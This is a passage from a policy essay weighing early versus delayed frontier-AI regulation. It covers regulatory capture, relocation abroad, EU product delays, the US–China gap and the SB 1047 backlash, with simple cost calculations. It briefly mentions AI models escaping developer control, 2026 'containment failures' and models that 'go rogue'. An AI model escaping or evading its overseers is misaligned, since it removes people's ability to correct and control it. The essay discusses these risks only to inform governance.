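Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, but would set licensing requirements for evaluators. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on company security and on models that escape their developer's control, but much weaker overall.

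Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the 50-person threshold from California law and that a government could abuse the power to halt a model. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without preemption, but promised to revise the wording on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that some AI mistakes are permanent, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. But Anthropic's fear of abuse had a basis, because earlier in 2026 a government directive on exports had led the company to take two of its models offline for everyone.

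On 7 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his team had written the text because some congressional offices asked for it, and that he had never read it. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also said he had drafted alternative versions of SB 1047 himself in 2024 and pushed for state laws stronger than SB 53. Critics online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some accused him of wanting strict rules to suppress open-weight competitors.

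The leaked draft does not fit that accusation very well. It would have made it harder for the government to stop any developer's model, including those of Anthropic's competitors, and a cheap audit would not keep anyone out of the market. The draft fits better with a company trying to limit the government's power over itself. Amodei's support for stricter state laws could reflect self-interest or a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, and the laws he supported would look the same either way. Congress has not passed the draft, so for now it is evidence of attempted influence rather than capture.

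### Whether capture makes rules too strict or too weak

Most AI policy experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected companies to weaken or prevent regulation. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at think tanks, universities and other research organisations, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against their competitors. In one, an economist said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. In another, a think tank executive said companies were not yet seeking such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful.

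This is a small study of opinions, and most of the people interviewed did not think AI policy in the United States had been captured at the time. The think-tank executive's reason is also less convincing now, since by June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with large profits to protect has more reason to keep competitors out.

Companies' behaviour since 2023 mostly supports the experts. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted. But the next year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed duties without requiring a licence. Amodei recalls that all the large companies hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation. Wei and colleagues report that companies also tried to raise the compute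 threshold in the EU's AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Smaller companies lobbied too, including the start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, sought an exemption that would have covered it.

Companies have also lobbied for preemption, including the failed moratorium on state AI laws. Preemption can be good for small firms. If ten states each require different paperwork that costs a company $200,000, a single federal rule might save it most of $2 million. But state frontier laws already exempt small developers, so overriding them mainly saves the largest developers money. Whether preemption is regulatory capture depends on what replaces the state laws, which is why safety advocates objected so strongly to the weak federal standard in Anthropic's draft.

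Companies that oppose regulation can also try to defeat it by raising fears of capture. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes this tactic, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. An investor in start-ups may be right that a licence would entrench OpenAI, but also benefits from having no rules at all.

### Whether waiting reduces capture

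The best argument for waiting is that a government could use the time to hire its own experts. Officials who can test a model themselves depend less on what its developer tells them. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in government, along with independent funding for researchers. But a government can hire experts without postponing every law, and reporting rules would give those experts information to study.

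Companies can also use the time. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Companies' own safety policies can become the starting point for later laws. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Basing laws on such practices may be sensible, since they are at least workable, but it lets the companies decide what counts as normal behaviour.

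Long periods without enforcement can make a later rule harder to apply. One funder told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken some existing rules for up to ten years because regulators did not understand what was happening. The funder said the lack of enforcement seemed more normal each year. An economist compared this to Uber, which disrupted the taxi business until cities had to legalise it.

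Public attention may affect companies' influence more than the age of the industry does. Four days after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had promised to change it. Few people cared about frontier legislation in 2023, but the draft appeared after a summer of AI incidents. If waiting brings more incidents and more attention, it may weaken the companies' influence for a while, but their lobbyists will still be there when the public loses interest and officials start writing the detailed rules.

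In the two-period model, whether acting early is better than waiting depends partly on which kind of capture is more likely. Suppose exemptions for small companies reduce k from 5 to 1 and K from 50 to 10. With the other starting values unchanged, acting early costs 38 and waiting costs 44. If a corrected rule is as likely to fail as a first rule passed after waiting, acting early costs about 45, and the choice is nearly even. But if companies also weaken the early rule so that it prevents only 20% of the harm instead of 50%, acting early costs about 55 under the original formula, and waiting is clearly better.

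Companies can weaken a later rule too. If they use the delay to reduce q, the chance that a government acts successfully after waiting, from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 60. Advocates of waiting who cite capture therefore need a reason to think that companies will have less influence over the later law than over the early one. Government expertise could reduce that influence, but only if legislators fund it during the delay.

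## Whether early rules move AI development abroad

A company that dislikes a country's law can also leave the country or withhold its products from it. Opponents of early rules often warn that the United States would lose AI to China this way. Law & Liberty's *Winning the AI Race*, an essay written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that a "premature zeal to regulate" endangers the economy and national security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects AI to advance whatever Western governments do, so it thinks American rules would mostly put the US at a disadvantage.

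In the two-period model, if AI development moved abroad, e would fall, because a law has little effect on developers beyond its reach. K would rise, because the country would lose an industry even if AI proved benign. The size of these effects depends on what "moving abroad" means.

### Four versions of the claim

| What might happen | What it requires | How strict a rule would probably have to be |
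|---|---|---|
| A developer relocates | Staff, chips, power and investors in a place the law does not reach | Very strict, such as a ban or a licence the developer cannot get |
| A developer withholds a product | Enough customers elsewhere | Mild, if the rule is unclear |
| New companies start elsewhere | Founders and investors who can choose where to begin | Moderate, since founders have little to move |
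| A rival country takes the lead | A capable rival, and slower progress in the leading country | Strict enough to slow research itself, probably for years |

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit. Leaving the EU would cost it $600 million a year, so it would rather pay $2 million, or even $200 million, to comply. Delaying one product by two months might cost it only a few million, so if its lawyers need that long to work out whether the product is legal, the company may well wait, even if the rule is mild.

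Whether a law drives AI development abroad depends as much on whom it covers as on how strict it is. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. Mistral, which is based in Paris, would have the same duties if it moved to Texas, unless it also gave up its European customers.

A law that regulates training within a territory is easier to avoid than one that regulates sales there. If California required a licence for large training runs inside the state, a developer could keep its staff in San Francisco and rent a data centre in Nevada, because engineers can run the job remotely. A national licence would be harder to avoid, especially while the US restricts exports of advanced chips, but it would still give developers a reason to train abroad, which a sales law would not.

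### What holds developers in place

Frontier developers need resources that are hard to find together outside the United States. According to MeriTalk's (2026) summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, the US has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude Chinese state funding, so the real difference is smaller. American restrictions also keep the most advanced chips out of China.

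Energy and skilled workers do less to keep AI development in the US. The Next Web reports that China leads in energy infrastructure, and MeriTalk reports that the US has become less able to attract AI talent from abroad. The Cato Institute, though worried about regulation, calls the Trump administration's failure to plan for foreign talent a mistake. A government that fears losing its AI industry might do more to keep it by issuing visas to foreign AI workers than by exempting developers from a reporting requirement.

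Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026. No frontier developer is known to have left because of it. xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, but Elon Musk had announced SpaceX's move from California to Texas in 2024, before SB 53 existed. Leaving would probably not exempt a developer from the law if it still served Californians, because SB 53's size thresholds don't depend on where a company is based.

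A year without departures under SB 53 is weak evidence of what a stricter law, such as a licensing scheme, would do, because SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law and Anthropic supported it. Threats to leave are also weak evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

There is even less evidence about new companies. Venture investment in the EU fell relative to the US after the GDPR took effect. But nobody seems to have measured whether founders of AI companies have chosen other countries because of the AI Act, and companies that never started in Europe are hard to count.

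### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Withheld products are much better documented. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% of its releases in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation.

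Most of that regulation was data protection law. In 2024, for example, Meta kept a Llama model that could handle images and sound out of the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement that Space War quoted. Meta's difficulty was working out how to comply with the GDPR. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

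Britain is a useful comparison because it kept broadly similar data protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the EU could have avoided some of the delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening the law.

The delays were also often minor. The longest wait for a model that was then the world's best was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could use that model through its programming interface from the first day. GovAI found no delays among public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy, such as the export directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline, may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models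 more than European regulation does.

Two later cases show how hard it is to identify the cause of a delay. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give other assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. The Commission replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had asked only for an 18-month exemption.

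Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* adds that Europeans would still get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to those devices too, so neither can have caused the delay. But the announcement does not settle who was right about the Digital Markets Act. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reported that in October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman described the delay as a way to pressure the Commission. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame the law for a delay, and GovAI had to rely on public sources for its explanations.

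The other case is OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. When OpenAI launched them on 29 September, it excluded individual subscribers in the EU, Switzerland and the UK but let business customers there use them, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to individual subscribers in all three on 2 December. The AI Act cannot fully explain the delay, since Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU.

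GovAI researcher John Lidiard told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should take into account what Europeans lose when they have to wait. But a delayed launch does not move research abroad, and it is easy to reverse. If the government repeals the law, the company can release the product the next day, whereas a laboratory that has moved its staff to another country may not come back.

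### What environmental rules did to industry

Economists have studied relocation for much longer in manufacturing, where strict pollution rules might drive factories to countries with looser ones. In a 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that such rules somewhat reduce trade, employment and investment in new plants in the short run, mainly in heavily polluting or energy-intensive industries. The effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

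Even when regulation has a small effect on average, its effect on some industries and firms can be large. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). For the 20 industries hit hardest by environmental regulation, they attributed to regulatory costs an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade. Rema Hanna, in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), found that the Clean Air Act led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign output by about 9%.

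Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found in a 2005 paper that environmental costs affected trade more in "footloose" industries, meaning those that can relocate easily. Frontier AI is footloose in that a company can serve customers anywhere over the internet. But like steelmaking, it depends on expensive facilities that need a lot of electricity, and its staff cluster in a few cities. This suggests that moderate rules would move little frontier development abroad, but a very costly rule could move a good deal.

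The comparison with factories is less reassuring for catastrophic risk. When 5% of a country's factories move abroad, most of their smoke goes with them, but if one AI developer in twenty moves and builds a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the country it left will suffer too.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

China could take the lead without any American company moving abroad, because its developers are already close behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, compared models from both countries in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, which a Beijing company published in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. Two months earlier, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek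 V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. The Next Web reports a gap of 2.7% in the Stanford index, which sounds much smaller.

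The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's study, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, too close to distinguish them. On rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In July the British and American testing bodies found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind on cyberattacks. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

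A lead of about six months could absorb some rules but not others. If a law requires a month of testing before each release, and developers work on the next model in the meantime, the lead shrinks once, by about a month. A law that made research itself 10% slower would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. Nobody has measured the most important number, how much any existing frontier AI law slows research, so claims that regulation will hand the lead to China rest on guesses.

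Law & Liberty names three Chinese advantages: plentiful data, state money and stolen technology. China would have all three even if the United States passed no AI law. The essay also cites China's approval of more than forty AI models for public use as a sign of its progress. But requiring approval before public release is a form of regulation, and Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite this.

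### Whether less careful developers would take over

Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. If the developers who obey a law are also the most careful, slowing them down could leave the most dangerous work to less careful developers.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The model never refused to help build software exploits in ten tasks. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. But the American record is not very reassuring either, given the containment failures of summer 2026.

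The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that China would reach the same capabilities at about the same time even if American developers slowed down. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the US accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models. If the accusation is true, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and a rule that made American companies protect their models better could even lengthen the American lead. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China may be less eager to take over the most dangerous research than the argument assumes.

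Foreign development that would happen anyway weakens later rules as well as early ones, so it doesn't favor waiting in particular. Suppose an early law drives a fifth of dangerous development abroad, which lowers e from 0.5 to 0.4. With the other starting values unchanged, the expected loss from acting early rises from 60 to about 66. If instead a fifth of the danger was always beyond the government's reach, neither an early law nor a later one could stop that part. Then q would also fall, from 0.7 to 0.56, and the loss from waiting would rise from 44 to about 55. Advocates of waiting can therefore count only the movement that an early rule causes, for which there is the least evidence.

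### How a rule can spread abroad

A rule can also change what companies do in other countries. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and later a book. Foreign companies follow a market's rules there when it is too valuable to leave, and they follow the strictest rules everywhere if making separate versions of a product is expensive. Foreign governments may then copy the law, sometimes because their own companies already comply with it and want their competitors to do the same.

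AI meets the second condition only in part. Apple and OpenAI could easily switch off a product in Europe and sell it elsewhere, so a European rule about product features may change little outside Europe. Training is harder to divide, because a developer will not want to pay for a second training run just for Europe. A rule about how developers test or secure a model before selling it could therefore protect people in other countries too. The similar transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois suggest that legislators copy each other, although it is hard to know whether any of these laws has changed how a company trains its models.

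Market access gives a government the least influence over the developers Winter and Bullock worry about most. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home, or gives its models away, loses little if the EU shuts it out, and Europeans can still download the models it gives away. Restraining that company would probably require an agreement with the Chinese government. ABC News reports that Chinese leaders have called for a global framework for governing AI, and that China's state security minister has warned about AI-assisted hacking. It is unknown whether they would accept limits on their own developers, and an American government with no rules of its own would have little to offer in exchange.

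## Backlash against badly designed rules and its cost to later safety efforts

A government whose first AI rules fail may find it hard to pass later ones. Companies and investors who organise against a poor rule may stay organised and fight the next one. The public may stop believing warnings about AI if the disasters that justified the rule never arrive. Supporters may use up money, favours and goodwill on a rule that achieves little. In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht warned that getting comprehensive regulation wrong could "spend valuable political capital".

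In the two-period model, a backlash would mainly make it harder to strengthen a weak rule. With a 90% chance of loosening an unneeded rule and a 50% chance of strengthening a weak one, acting early is slightly better than waiting, with a loss of 42 compared with 44. If a backlash reduces the chance of strengthening the rule to 30%, the loss from acting early rises to 51. Even a mild backlash could make waiting the better choice, because this happens once the chance of strengthening the rule falls below about 46%.

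### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Much of the evidence comes from natural hazards, because forecasters issue storm warnings often enough for researchers to count the false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

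False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, asked coastal residents of the Carolinas about two 1996 hurricanes and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. This may be because people can follow a hurricane on television for days and see how narrowly it missed them.

Failing to warn people can damage trust more than warning them unnecessarily. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes a 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. No major eruption followed, but later observers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn people before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. The study also reports that people lose trust fastest when they take each alert as a firm prediction,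 and that forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty.

People get angry about careless alarms. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was incoming. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* found that social media posts moved from fear to blaming the agency for the alert and its slow correction. But the alert was an operating error rather than a wrong forecast, and angry posts do not show that residents would ignore another alert.

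None of this applies exactly to AI. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so residents know when it was wrong. But 20 years without an AI catastrophe would not disprove a forecast that there was a 10% chance of one in that time. This protects careful forecasters, but also careless ones, because the public cannot easily tell them apart. Advocates who justify a law by predicting a disaster by a particular date run a much bigger risk of being proved wrong. Even if a law prevents a disaster, the warning that led to it can look like a false alarm, because the public never sees the disaster.

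### GPT-2

The AI warning that critics most readily call a false alarm is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company announced the model in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers thought this was absurd or a publicity stunt. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his blog post about it "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

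OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 was clearly not very dangerous. But OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment in responsible release, and it may have been right about where the technology was heading, since language models did later become good enough to write convincing spam.

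It is hard to find lasting harm to anyone's credibility. In April 2026, Anthropic still restricted access to Claude Mythos on safety grounds. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites September polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. These polls cannot show how many people would have believed the warnings if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2. They also measure the general public, most of whom had probably never heard of GPT-2, while the mockery came from researchers. Still, any damage from the episode did not prevent most Americans from taking such warnings seriously seven years later.

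### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test of whether opponents stay organised. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with support from AI safety groups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and, according to Fortune (2024), developers who spent over $10 million adapting one. Developers would have had to test these models before and after release and be able to shut them down completely, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

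More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by over three to one. They did not all object to the same thing:

- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill rested on "science fiction fantasies".
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.
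- OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024) also called for a national approach.
- Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI complained of vague definitions and compute thresholds that would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.
- Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would badly damage open-source AI.

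The complaint about compute thresholds has held up well, but some of the other complaints would apply to almost any state law on frontier models. Peter Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation, made this criticism of Ball and Frazier, among others, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He said that all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. He argued that rejecting a fairly good bill on such grounds was more likely to produce a worse law, or none, than a better one.

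Wiener and his colleagues changed the bill several times. A California State Assembly committee proposed letting a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and requiring outside audits from 2028. In August, Wiener removed that office. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would instead publish their safety plans and take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in injury cases. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

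California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting. But he did not endorse waiting in general, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

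Astral Codex Ten argued that Newsom's reasons were a pretext and that wealthy donors had influenced him. Investors do not seem to have expected the bill to do much harm. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave it about a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if investors had thought it would badly damage AI companies, those companies' shares should have jumped when it failed. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is weak evidence about small private companies, although a serious threat to them should also have worried investors in Nvidia, which sells them chips.

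Much of the opposition to SB 1047 therefore seems to have been out of proportion to what the bill would have cost, and the amendments won over only one of the large developers that opposed or doubted it. This weakens the case for waiting, because if companies resist any binding rule that might constrain them, a better-informed bill in a few years will meet similar resistance.

### Whether SB 1047 hurt or helped SB 53

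The bill that followed the veto of SB 1047 was milder. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law and does not require the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have. After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 had predicted that technology companies would regret their victory because the next bill would be much harsher.

SB 53 also had far fewer opponents. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to support it, and according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be at war with Wiener. Trade groups representing Google, Amazon and Meta still opposed the bill, and Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill* reports that legislators reduced the detail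 companies would have to disclose, partly at the industry's request.

One reading is that the failure of SB 1047 weakened later bills, because legislators learned how little the industry would tolerate and stopped asking for more. California went without a frontier law for another year, and Wiener came back with a weaker bill, SB 53, which then influenced other states. In December 2025 the newsletter Transformer reported that New York's governor was trying to turn that state's RAISE Act into something like SB 53. The original RAISE Act would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against disasters, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

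The other reading is that SB 1047 helped lead to SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a working group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's office says that SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations. Astral Codex Ten had doubted that anything would come of Newsom's promise. Anthropic said its support for SB 53 drew on lessons from the earlier bill, whose technical mandates it thought too prescriptive. After the veto, Ball had suggested that supporters split SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits. SB 53 included the first two, and he supported it.

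The second reading explains more of what happened, because SB 53's supporters can point to a working group and recommendations that would probably not have existed without the earlier bill. But it is easier to see what a failed bill led to than what it prevented. Nobody knows whether a disclosure bill introduced in 2024 would have passed at once and allowed California to move on to safeguards by 2025.

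SB 1047 was vetoed, so it cannot show what happens when a bad rule fails in practice. A law that required heavy paperwork from developers and then failed to prevent a serious accident might harm public trust much more than a vetoed bill would.

### The attempt to stop state AI laws

The opponents of state regulation took their campaign to Congress, where Republicans in 2025 added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to President Trump's main budget bill. State legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and companies feared having to follow different rules in each state. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban's opponents ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman close to Trump's movement, to Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democratic senator. Leicht thought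 the contest had been much closer than the vote suggests.

Companies were reacting mostly to rules they expected, so the moratorium is hard to describe as a reaction to failed safety laws. When Salib wrote about it in June 2025, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, and Colorado's law on AI discrimination had not taken effect. An advocate of waiting could still argue that many hasty bills provoked the attempt to ban them all, and that the ban would have stopped good laws along with bad ones.

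Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law that again focused on preemption. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised people trying to pass AI policy to prepare for the period just after the November midterms.

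By that November, a blanket ban had lost support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan released a version of the FRONTIER Act with a federal "floor", a term that usually means states may pass stricter rules. The repeated attempts at preemption show that the industry's allies stayed organised, but this was not enough to get them what they wanted.

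### Campaign groups and the midterms

Some of the investors who fought SB 1047 stayed organised after winning and later paid for election campaigns. In August 2025 they and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Conway, a major donor to Newsom, had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The network wanted light regulation and federal preemption. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* says that many of its backers despised Wiener for his work on both California bills.

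Supporters of regulation formed a rival network, Public First, which had substantial funding from Anthropic and backed candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

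The industry did worse in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on.

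An industry's campaign spending may matter more because it frightens legislators than because it wins races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs gave small sums to many candidates who were certain to win, and the resulting high win rate made members of Congress afraid to oppose the industry. Heavy losses in competitive races weaken that fear. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the AI industry to lose influence in the same way. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it.

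The results are weaker evidence about voters' views on AI. Democrats won by a landslide, and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported lost. Groups that favour regulation also outspent industry groups, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In another, which let people name any issue, less than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Was this the AI election?*. Both results can be true if many people care about AI but care more about something else.

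Supporters of regulation were stronger in 2026 than when they lost over SB 1047, which is the fact that matters most for the backlash argument. Political capital does not seem to be a fixed sum that a defeat uses up. Astral Codex Ten predicted as much after the veto, saying that supporters had gained allies on the left and put their warnings on record before most people took them seriously. The AI incidents of summer 2026 probably helped them more than anything they had done in 2024. A movement that loses a fight may recover if later events support its warnings, but it is less likely to if the following years are quiet.

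### Anger at inaction

Governments can also provoke a backlash by doing too little. Pluribus News reported in 2024 that state policymakers around the country believed they had waited too long to regulate social media and digital privacy, which made them more eager to act on AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for technology supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". The following month, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. The people who predicted harsher bills after SB 1047 may have been right, though the proposals came two years later than they expected.

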